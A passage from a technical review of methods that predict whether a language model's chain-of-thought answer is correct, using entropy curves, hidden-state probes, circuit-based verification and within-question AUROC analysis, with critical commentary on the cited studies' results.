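Wrong traces had higher next-token uncertainty than right ones at the beginning, middle and end in all five models, and their uncertainty usually fell less as the trace went on. *InfoDensity* (2026) found a similar pattern on four maths benchmarks, where right traces ended with much lower entropy than wrong ones. On the two harder benchmarks, the entropy of wrong traces from two Qwen base models stayed flat or rose slightly.

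Linearity is a less dependable sign. A straight line fitted the curves of right traces better in Llama 3.1, but those of wrong traces better in the reasoning models. According to the paper's abstract, right traces decline more steeply and less linearly, but its discussion associates a steeper slope with wrong traces. The detailed results support the abstract on slope, but on linearity they support it only for the reasoning models.

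One of the gradient measures of uncertainty, when computed for the final answer, was lower when that answer was wrong. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret this as the model taking poorly supported steps towards an answer that resembles its training data. If so, low uncertainty about the answer itself is not always a sign that it is correct.

They also followed Qwen 3 through a dice problem that asks how much more likely one event is than another. The expected answer is the difference between the two probabilities, 25%, but the model used the ratio and answered 200%. Uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens at the point where the model chose the ratio. However, a rule that flagged the highest peak would have missed this mistake, because the highest peaks came at the opening of the trace and at the heading before the final answer, where there was no reasoning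 to check.

### What a learned combination gains over an average

Yu and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. Their profile of each trace has 27 numbers: the average log-probability and average entropy in each of eight equal stretches, plus eleven overall figures such as the slopes and the average log-probability of the last 30 tokens. They fitted a logistic regression to these numbers and kept all answers to a question in the same fold. The AUROC rose from 0.822 to 0.855 on GSM8K and from 0.627 to 0.819 on MATH-500. Across all five benchmarks, it rose by an average of 0.117.

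It is less clear that the shape of the curve accounts for the profile's performance. In a separate test on three of the models and four of the benchmarks, a classifier using log-probability, entropy and trace length reached 0.844. The 27-number profile averaged 0.805 on the same benchmarks over all six models. Althoubi's average AUROC for length alone on MATH-500 was also higher than the profile's. These comparisons involve different models, so they are inconclusive, but anyone using such a profile should check that it predicts correctness better than trace length alone.

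Length can also distort uncertainty scores. *U-Space* lengthened traces without adding information, keeping the question and answer fixed. Some scores rose and others fell, depending on how they combined values across tokens.

In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) give better evidence that the order of the probabilities is useful. They trained a network of about five million weights to process the log-probabilities of 20 tokens at each position, in sequence. On a mix of reasoning and general tasks, its F1 score, averaged over right and wrong answers, was 0.67, compared with 0.43 for logistic regression on summary statistics for the whole answer. The network's AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.56 for length alone. But Shapiro and colleagues ran existing answers from published datasets through Llama 3.1 8B, so they measured how probable the text was under Llama, not how uncertain the original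 writer was.

*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tested a much simpler feature, whether entropy over the possible final answers fell at every step. When it did, 69% of answers were right (152 of 221). The published odds ratio of 2.5 implies that about 47% of the other answers were right. The total fall in entropy had almost no correlation with correctness. This supports the idea that the pattern of the fall matters, but this yes-or-no feature makes enough errors that it is better suited to choosing answers to recheck than to certifying them.

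Yu and colleagues got a larger improvement by asking the model for its answer again. They added "The final answer is" to the end of the reasoning and let the model write up to 16 more tokens. The new answer matched the original for 87.6% of right traces and 24.7% of wrong ones. Adding whether the answers matched, along with the new answer's probabilities, to the profile raised the average AUROC from 0.789 to 0.894. Some of the mismatches may come from traces that never reached an answer, which a check for completion would also catch.

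### Landscape of Thoughts

An entropy curve shows how concentrated the probabilities are but not which answer is most likely, as *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) proves. Two traces can have identical curves while one moves towards the right answer and the other towards a wrong one. In *Landscape of Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) preserve this information by measuring, after every sentence, how close the model is to each option of a multiple-choice question.

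The distance from state s (the question and the reasoning so far) to option c is

d(s, c) = p(c | s)^(−1/|c|)

where p(c | s) is the probability that the model would write that option next and |c| is its length in tokens. The exponent stops long options from seeming remote just because they have more tokens. Suppose there are five one-token options, with probability 0.6 for the first and 0.1 for each of the others. The distances are 1.67 and four times 10. Zhou and colleagues then divide by the total, which gives 0.04 for the favoured option and 0.24 for each of the rest.

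They plotted these positions for Llama models of four sizes and noticed that wrong traces settled near their final answer earlier than right ones. To measure this, they estimated the factor by which the distance to the trace's final position changes with each step. For Llama 3.1 70B with ordinary step-by-step prompting, the factor was 0.975 in wrong traces, meaning the distance shrank, and 1.026 in right ones, meaning the distance grew. They also defined consistency, which is 1 at a step if the nearest option is the same as at the end and 0 otherwise. They report that it was higher in right traces. The two findings are hard to reconcile, since a trace that settles early should agree with its own ending more often.

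The classifier is a random forest that receives the distances to all the options and the consistency value for each step. The forest can infer convergence speed from how the distances change, although this is not a separate input. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 20 questions per dataset, with ten traces sampled per question, and used its predictions to weight the votes of ten new traces.

On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, accuracy rose by only two percentage points on average over an unweighted vote, and by five at most, across four models with four prompting or search methods each. It never fell, but the test used 50 questions, so two points is about one question. The paper reports the effect on voting but not the forest's AUROC, so the forest can't be compared directly with the uncertainty profiles.

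The gain was larger on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. With 40 traces per question, the forest raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B to 68%, while the unweighted vote stayed at around 30%. Guessing should score about 50%, so something was wrong with the model's answers or the way the program extracted them. A classifier could therefore gain a great deal just by learning to treat the model's usual answer as wrong.

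The forest's inputs may also have leaked the correct answer. For its plots, the team reordered the options so that the correct one always came first, and the paper does not make clear whether the inputs kept that order. The small gains on AQuA suggest that they did not.

The method suits multiple-choice questions because it needs a list of possible answers to measure distances to. For open-ended maths, Zhou and colleagues had a language model invent three wrong answers, removed the implausible ones by hand and added the correct answer. That works for studying past traces but not for predicting correctness when nobody knows the answer. They suggest using clusters of the model's own sampled answers as the options instead.

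### Access to the model

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability | The probability of each token written |
| 27-number profile of Yu and colleagues | The same, plus the five most probable tokens at each position |
| HALT | Log-probabilities of 20 tokens at each position |
| Entropy curves of Grünefeld and colleagues | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Gradient curves of Grünefeld and colleagues | The model's weights |
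| Landscape of Thoughts | The probability of every option after every step |

Some commercial services return log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, while others return none. Shapiro and colleagues found that the top 20 cover 95% to 99.7% of the probability in twelve models, so keeping only the top 20 usually loses little. It can still lose much of the entropy at a single position. In the earlier example, where one token has probability 0.95, the 5% in the tail accounts for nearly all the entropy.

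Landscape of Thoughts also needs a separate pass through the model for each option at each step. Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 21 steps per trace, so a five-option question takes roughly 100 passes, while an outcome reward model typically needs one. Zhou and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini because their public interfaces do not give the probability of a user-supplied answer.

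## What do the model's internal states reveal?

Simple probes trained on a language model's hidden states can help predict whether its answer is right. On maths problems, they usually reach an AUROC between about 0.65 and 0.9, though their accuracy is often only a few points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Analysing the computation behind a single step of reasoning detected errors better than ordinary probes did in the one study that compared them, but it takes far more computing.

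### How a probe is made

If Llama 3.1 8B writes a trace of 2,000 tokens, its 32 layers compute 64,000 hidden states, or about 262 million numbers. A probe can use only a small part of this, so the researcher has to choose which layers and tokens to read and how to combine them.

Early layers stay close to the words themselves, while late layers are closer to the prediction of the next token. Many researchers try several layers and keep the one that works best on held-out data. They often use the last token because its hidden state can draw on everything the model has written so far. Averaging over all the tokens covers the whole trace but can dilute a brief sign of an error. LiLaVe instead scores its eighty vectors separately and averages the scores. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) joins two hidden states end to end, one from before the model asks a question about its problem and one from after.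 The pair predicted the model's eventual success better than either did alone, with Brier scores from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B.

The simplest probe is the logistic regression described earlier, with the numbers of a hidden state as its features. Researchers usually standardise these numbers first, by subtracting each one's average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 1 and −1, and training had set the weights to 1.5 and −0.5 and the constant to 0.2. The sum would be 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.90 that the answer is correct. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, which researchers call a "correctness direction", and the linear probe measures how far a hidden state lies along it.

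A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,097 parameters, too few to solve the problem itself, so a good score suggests that the information was already in the hidden state. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses linear probes for this reason, but its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a reasoning trace into a run without reasoning will produce the right answer, rather than whether a given answer is correct.

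When a probe reads a trace partway through, the correctness of the final answer may be a poor label, because a trace that ends in a wrong answer may have been heading toward the right one for most of its length. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) therefore also samples several continuations from one point in a trace and trains probes to predict the share that reach a correct answer.

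### Judging intermediate answers

A reasoning model often writes down an answer, then checks it or tries another approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used these intermediate answers to train probes. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted any answer from each chunk and compared it with the answer key. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. One trace therefore yields several labelled examples. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, produced 7,379 training chunks from up to 1,000 GSM8K problems.

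The probe reads only the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the chunk. It is a small neural network with two layers:

p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

Here e is the hidden state, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ is the same sigmoid function as in logistic regression. The first layer reduces the hidden state to 16 or 32 numbers, and the second turns those into a probability. Zhang and colleagues also tried leaving out the first layer, which makes the probe linear. For each of 24 combinations of model and dataset, they took the ten settings that did best on validation data and kept the one with the smallest network. In 15 cases this was the linear probe. Because most intermediate answers were right, they also gave right and wrong answers different weights in training.

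They tested six models on two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH), a harder American school maths competition (AIME) and a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles (KnowLogic). The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The column for the more common outcome gives the approximate accuracy of always guessing that outcome, calculated from the probe's accuracy, precision and recall. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual rates of correct answers, as in Kadavath and colleagues' work.

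| Problems | Commoner outcome | Probe accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| MATH | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| KnowLogic | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The probe ranks the maths answers well and the logic answers rather poorly. On AIME, only about 12% of the intermediate answers were right, so calling every answer wrong would have been slightly more accurate than using the probe. Giving every answer a score of 0.12 would also have given a Brier score of about 0.10, as good as the probe's. The probe still ranks right AIME answers above wrong ones most of the time (AUROC 0.80), but its probabilities add little.

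Larger models mostly gave better results. Across all six models, the probe's accuracy ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 on GSM8K, 0.80 to 0.89 on MATH, 0.75 to 0.91 on AIME and 0.62 to 0.78 on KnowLogic. The most impressive result was for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, where the probe was 91% accurate and always giving the same verdict would have been right about half the time, but this test had 104 intermediate answers from just 25 problems. The least impressive was for QwQ-32B on GSM8K, where the probe classified almost every answer as correct. Its accuracy was 0.83, but its F1 score on wrong answers works out at less than 0.1.

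The calibration error was below 0.1 for most of the 24 combinations, including every model on GSM8K, where it was between 0.01 and 0.05. It reached 0.13 for QwQ-32B on MATH and for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, and 0.14 for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME, although the paper describes it as below 0.1 throughout. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so some of the error on it may be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on hidden states from earlier in each chunk, before the model had written its answer. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% halfway and 74% near the end, compared with 79% at the peak. Always guessing "right" would have scored about 70% on the complete chunks, so the early accuracies alone do not prove that the probe can predict mistakes. AUROC, a fairer measure here, also rose closer to the answer.

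#### Stopping early

If a probe can recognise a right answer partway through a trace, the model could stop there. Zhang and colleagues tested this with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH by accepting the first intermediate answer that the probe scored above a threshold. Without early stopping, the model got 88.6% of the problems right. With a threshold of 0.9, it got the same share right and used 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, it used 24% fewer tokens and accuracy fell to 88.2%, a loss of about two problems out of 500.

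Some of this saving would be possible without a probe, because a model that has answered once often repeats itself. For comparison, the team stopped every trace after the same fixed number of intermediate answers. With a similar number of tokens, accuracy was about 82.5% using this method and 87.4% using the probe with a threshold of 0.8, so the probe does help to choose when to stop. The test used finished traces that the team had already divided into chunks, whereas a live system would have to detect each intermediate answer as the model wrote it.

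Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether they are right but do not make full use of this information. They also suggest that the information comes from reasoning training, because a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version without that training, did much worse on MATH. Unequal training data weakens this comparison. The Instruct model gives one answer per problem, so its probe had at most about 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model's probe had 6,259. LiLaVe, trained on 5,000 answers, reached an AUROC of 0.88 on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, so a shortage of examples may explain much of the difference.

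### Comparing the end of the reasoning with the start

The hidden state at the end of a trace reflects the question as well as the reasoning. CLUE tries to remove the question's influence by subtracting the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end. Liang, Li and colleagues introduced the method in *CLUE* (2025) and published a later version as *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026).

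The models they studied write one marker before their reasoning and another after it. CLUE records the hidden state at every layer for both markers and computes the difference:

Δ = h_end − h_start

Liang and colleagues did this for 10,000 right and 10,000 wrong traces and averaged the differences within each group. To classify a new trace, CLUE measures how far its Δ is from each average:

d(Δ, V) = (1/L) Σ ‖Δ_l − V_l‖

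Here V is one of the two averages, L is the number of layers, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance within layer l. If the trace is closer to the average for right traces, CLUE predicts that it is right. For example, suppose a model has one layer and two numbers per hidden state, and these go from (1, 2) to (4, 6), a difference of (3, 4). If the average is (3, 3) for right traces and (0, 4) for wrong ones, the distances are 1 and 3, so CLUE predicts that the trace is right.

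Liang and colleagues describe CLUE as training-free because it has no weights to adjust. It still needs thousands of labelled traces, so it needs much the same data as a trained probe. If it used a single layer, it would be a linear probe, because the boundary between traces closer to one average and traces closer to the other is flat, and the weights are the difference between the two averages.

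The labelled traces came from AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and the harder problems in MATH. The team tested CLUE on 64 answers to each problem in AIME 2024 and 2025, generated by two models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. They compared it with GPT-4o, which judged the part of each response after the reasoning. The figures below are percentages.

| Model and test | Commoner outcome | GPT-4o accuracy | CLUE accuracy | Right answers accepted by CLUE | Wrong answers rejected by CLUE |
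|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 58.6 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 87.4 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 65.0 | 59.2 | 85.2 | 82.9 | 86.4 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 80.1 | 81.1 | 89.5 | 51.3 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 70.1 |

CLUE was much more accurate than a constant guess for Nemotron but only about two points more accurate for Polaris. It is still somewhat useful for Polaris because it caught 51% and 70% of the wrong answers, while a constant guess would catch none. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is a weak judge of competition maths by current standards. It did even worse when it saw the full reasoning, with accuracies between 47% and 64%.

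CLUE can also choose among several answers. Liang and colleagues ranked the 64 answers to each problem by their distance from the average correct trace, then either took the closest one or held a majority vote among the closest 4, 8 or 16. The table includes GPQA, the graduate-level science test, for which they kept the averages from maths problems. The last column gives the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 64, which is the upper limit for any selection method.

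| Model and test | Vote among all 64 | Closest answer | Vote among closest 16 | Any of 64 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 63.3 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 44.4 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 83.8 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 56.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 88.4 |
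| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 61.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 94.9 |

The vote among the closest 16 answers was never worse than the vote among all 64. But each AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The largest gain, from 56.7% to 70.0%, is four problems, and the other gains on AIME are at most two problems. On GPQA, taking only the closest answer did worse than an ordinary vote for two of the three models.

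Liang and colleagues also tested CLUE on WebInstruct-verified, which covers subjects such as physics, law and finance, this time using averages computed from that dataset's training questions. CLUE correctly judged 60.4% of Nemotron's answers and 59.2% of Polaris's, more than GPT-4o did for either model. Judging by the paper's solution counts, only 32% of Nemotron's answers appear to have been right, in which case calling every answer wrong would have been 68% accurate.

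CLUE appears to work best with models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets explicit signals about wrong answers. For two models trained only to imitate good solutions, voting among the 16 answers CLUE ranked highest did little or no better than voting among all 64. When CLUE instead used the hidden states Nemotron produced from one of these models' traces, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 76.7% to 80.0%, a difference of one problem. Zhang and colleagues got good results from models trained only by imitation, so the hidden states of such models contain information about correctness. CLUE may miss this information because it treats all the numbers in a layer alike, whereas a trained probe can give more weight to the ones that matter.

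The average hidden states of right and wrong traces were furthest apart in the last layers. Hidden states tend to get larger in later layers, which by itself would increase the distance. But the plots also show the two groups overlapping less in later layers, so the separation seems to improve with depth.

#### The path in between

CLUE ignores everything between the two markers. *Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from LCoT2Tree's) treats the last layer's hidden states as a path with one point per token. It first reduces each hidden state to its position along eight directions in which right and wrong traces move most differently. It then computes the path's displacement, which is the straight-line distance between the first and last points divided by the number of tokens, and its curvature, which is how sharply it turns on average. Right traces tend to have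 more displacement and less curvature. The classifier fits a bell-shaped distribution to these two numbers for right traces and another for wrong traces, then works out which is more likely to have produced a new trace.

A predictor based on two well-chosen numbers had a higher AUROC than the better of two ordinary probes in 21 of 24 comparisons across four models and six benchmarks. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it scored 0.806 on GSM8K and 0.749 on MATH, compared with 0.800 and 0.747 for the better probe. The average lead was about 0.016, and ten of the 21 leads were smaller than 0.01, so the two numbers seem to do about as well as a probe with thousands of weights.

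Trace length could explain some of this. The path's total displacement grows more slowly than the number of tokens, so dividing displacement by token count gives long traces low scores, and wrong traces tend to be long. *Beyond Scalars* reports similar AUROCs (0.748 to 0.775) for problems that need few, several or many steps, which suggests that the method does not just detect difficult problems. But the paper's main comparison does not include a classifier that uses length alone.

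### Judging single steps

A probe can also judge a single step of the reasoning instead of the answer. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The best probes were up to 85% accurate at telling right steps from wrong ones. A linear classifier then combined the outputs of the best heads.

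The correct steps came from the datasets' own solutions and GPT-4o wrote the incorrect ones, so a classifier could do well by detecting GPT-4o's style. To see whether the classifier helps with a model's own steps, Chen and colleagues used it to help choose among candidate next steps as the model reasoned. Averaged over five benchmarks, the accuracy of three Llama 2 models was 1.5 to 3.7 points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting, and 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than with majority voting. This suggests that the classifier detects some real errors, but the benefit is small.

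#### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

A probe can show that a hidden state is associated with errors, but not how the model made them. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to the cause by analysing the computation that produced each reasoning step. They applied their four-stage method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

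The first stage makes the model easier to interpret. Each layer contains an MLP, a block that transforms each token's hidden state separately, and the individual numbers inside it rarely have a clear meaning. Zhao and colleagues replaced every MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to produce the same output from the same input. Each transcoder has 131,072 internal features, but at most 128 are active for any one token, so a single feature is more likely to stand for something recognisable, such as multiplication.

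The second stage builds an attribution graph for each step. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. A link between two nodes shows how much one contributed to the other. The program starts from the model's output at the last token of the step and works backwards to find the strongest contributions.

In the third stage, the program keeps the parts of the graph that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and summarises them in a fixed list of numbers. Some describe the graph as a whole, such as the number of active features and the entropy of the next token. Others describe how strongly the features are active, how much influence they have and which layers they are in. The rest describe the graph's shape, such as how densely its nodes are linked and the length of the shortest path from the question to the output. In the last stage,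 gradient-boosted trees use these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

The team tested CRV on Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false), arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. For the first two, they kept a label only when a program and a larger Llama model both gave it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model and some manual review. They discarded all steps after the first wrong one in each trace, since it is unclear whether a valid calculation that uses a wrong number from an earlier step should count as right. The table gives AUROCs.

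| Task | Share of steps wrong | CRV | Best other method | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.529 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.542 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.559 |

In each case, the next-best method after CRV was an untrained score computed from the model's output at the last token. CRV did much better, especially on arithmetic. Its advantage over probes may be overstated, though, because the linear probe did surprisingly badly. The team picked the probe's layer using a small validation set, and for both Boolean logic and GSM8K they chose layer 0, before the model has done any computation. An average of hidden states at that layer shows only which tokens the step contains. The validation set had so few wrong steps that a better layer could easily have scored worse by chance.

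On arithmetic, the shape of the graph contributed less to CRV's performance than the features did. Leaving out the numbers that describe shape lowered AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while leaving out those that describe the features lowered it to 0.883. Building the graph from the last token of the previous step, before the model had written the step in question, lowered AUROC to 0.860 on arithmetic but left it at 0.703 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, CRV may therefore be detecting that the next step is hard rather than that the model has just made a mistake.

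#### Why precision stays low

A classifier with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Of 100,000 Boolean steps, only about 200 would be wrong. To catch 95% of those, CRV would also have to flag 79% of the correct steps. It would flag roughly 79,000 steps in total, of which 190, or about one in 400, would be actual errors.

Raising the cutoff for flagging a step helps, but not enough. In 100,000 steps with 200 errors, a classifier that catches half the errors with only one false alarm for each can wrongly flag no more than 100 of the 99,800 correct steps, or 0.1%. The usual summary measure is average precision, which is the share of flagged steps that are actually wrong, averaged over all possible cutoffs. CRV's average precision on Boolean logic was about 1%, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. It was 29% on arithmetic, where errors are six times as common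 and CRV separates them better from correct steps, and 14% on GSM8K.

#### Transfer and cost

Zhao and colleagues trained CRV on each task and tested it on the others. Each row of the table is a training task, and each column gives the AUROC on one test task.

| Training data | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
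| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

The classifiers transferred to some extent between Boolean logic and arithmetic, which both involve simplifying an expression with brackets. They transferred very little between either of these tasks and GSM8K, and in two cases the classifier did worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph. Training on all three tasks restored nearly all the performance on arithmetic and GSM8K, but only part of it on Boolean logic. So one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it is trained on examples of each.

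CRV also requires a lot of computation. It involves training a transcoder for every layer, for which the team used 32 data-centre GPUs, and then building a graph for every step of every trace. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it takes orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary probes or output-based checks. They recommend it as a research tool rather than for routine use.

### From detecting errors to correcting them

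CRV's features give researchers something specific to change when the model makes a mistake. In one case, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication as wrong. In the graph for that step, Zhao and colleagues found a highly active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. They set the feature to zero and let the model continue from just before the mistake. This time the model added 14 and 7 to get 21, then multiplied by 7 to get the right answer, 147.

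In a second case, the model evaluated −(5 + 4 × 9) as −42, apparently because it subtracted 41 from −1. Strengthening a multiplication feature led it to multiply 41 by −1 instead and get the correct answer, −41.

These cases show that individual features can affect whether a step is right. They are weaker evidence that the patterns CRV detects cause errors in general, because the team describes only two successful corrections, and in each case a person had to work out which operation the model needed. In the first, suppressing multiplication also left addition as the obvious alternative.

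In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 3 million parameters on a puzzle in which the player combines up to six numbers to reach a target and can go back after a bad move. Linear probes on the model's hidden states predicted whether its final answer would be right better than chance from early in the trace, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The team then tried to improve the model's reasoning by pushing its hidden states in directions associated with correct answers. They used the directions found by the probes, the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, and directions optimised to make a correct answer more likely. None of these consistently improved the model's reasoning.

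The two studies' results are compatible because Zhao and colleagues changed a feature tied to one operation, while Nwadike and colleagues looked for a direction that would improve reasoning in general. A probe may detect a by-product of the model's success or failure, in which case it can predict an error without helping anyone prevent it.

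## Do the classifiers recognise right answers or only easy questions?

A classifier can get a high AUROC just by recognising which questions are easy for the model. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind Landscape of Thoughts) illustrates this with a model that answers two questions ten times each. The model gets the first question right nine times, and all ten answers receive a score of 1. It gets the second right only once, and all ten answers receive a score of 0. The AUROC across all twenty answers is 0.9. But every answer to the same question has the same score, so the AUROC within each question is 0.5, and the scores don't help pick out a right answer.

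### Splitting the AUROC

The pairs of right and wrong answers behind an AUROC come either from the same question or from two different ones, and the pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the two kinds:

AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

Each N is a number of pairs, and each A is the AUROC for those pairs alone. The example has ten right and ten wrong answers, which makes 100 pairs. Eighteen are same-question pairs, all of them ties, so A_same is 0.5. Of the other 82, 81 contain a right answer to the easy question and a wrong answer to the hard one, and the right answer scores higher. The last pair contains the right answer to the hard question and the wrong answer to the easy one, and the wrong answer scores higher. Each tie counts as half, so the overall AUROC is (9 + 81) / 100 = 0.9.

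The share of same-question pairs shrinks as the number of questions grows. If a model had the same success rate on each of 100 questions, 1% of all pairs would be same-question pairs. In practice the share is even smaller, because a question that the model always or never gets right contributes no such pairs.

Researchers calculate a within-question AUROC by computing the AUROC separately for each question that has both right and wrong answers, then averaging the results. This requires several answers per question, which many studies of correctness classifiers do not have.

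### Certainty within and between questions

Zhou and colleagues applied this test to two Qwen3 models, two Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model made 512 attempts at every question in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond (a 198-question version of GPQA), which gave about 660,000 traces across all five models.

The team measured certainty in four ways, using the 20 most probable tokens at each position and averaging over the trace. The first is the log-probability of the top token, and the second is the negative of the entropy. The third is Self-Certainty, computed here from the 20 tokens alone. The fourth is the logit gap, the log-probability of the top token minus that of the twentieth. If those two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001, the logit gap is about 9.1.

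The table shows the results for the logit gap, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Same-question pairs | Different-question pairs | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |

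The logit gap has an average pooled AUROC of 0.799, but given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it ranks the right one higher only 58% of the time. For Gemma 4-26B it does no better than chance. The pooled AUROC is barely affected by this weakness because 99% of the pairs involve two different questions. Even if the logit gap ranked every same-question pair correctly, the average would rise only to about 0.803.

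Self-certainty gave almost the same results as the logit gap. Entropy and the top token's log-probability did worse, with pooled AUROCs of about 0.70 and same-question AUROCs of 0.51. The AUROC was higher for different-question pairs than for same-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 47 of them.

The 0.583 gives more weight to questions with many right-wrong pairs. When Zhou and colleagues weighted questions equally, the within-question AUROC for the logit gap was 0.615. They also compared pairs of questions, and the one with the higher success rate had the higher average score 74% of the time. This fell to 67% when they left out questions that a model always or never got right, and the difference from the within-question AUROC was then no longer clearly above zero (0.051, with a 95% interval from −0.007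 to 0.112). Much of the logit gap's advantage at ranking questions, compared with ranking answers to the same question, therefore comes from the very easy and very hard ones.

Certainty also depends on the kind of text the model is writing. Tokens that contain digits had an average logit gap of 23.1, compared with 14.6 for ordinary words, so a trace with a lot of arithmetic can look more certain whether or not the arithmetic is right. However, leaving out digits and a few unclassifiable tokens raised the within-question AUROC by only 0.008.

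#### Difficulty shows early, correctness late

Zhou and colleagues then computed the logit gap from different parts of the trace. The middle column gives the share of question pairs that the gap ranked correctly.

| Part of the trace | Ranking questions | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Whole trace | 0.740 | 0.615 |

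The first 1,000 tokens of a trace distinguish easy questions from hard ones nearly as well as the whole trace does, but they contain no usable information about which answers to the same question will be right. That information is mostly near the end, and the last 5% of the trace gave the highest within-question AUROC, 0.651. Removing the final answer from the last 1,000 tokens left their within-question AUROC almost unchanged, so the information does not come only from the answer.

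Question difficulty may also explain why Grünefeld and colleagues needed only the first 300 tokens to predict correctness on GSM8K. Reasoning might go wrong that early, but a classifier that mainly detected difficulty would give the same result.

#### Using each signal where it works

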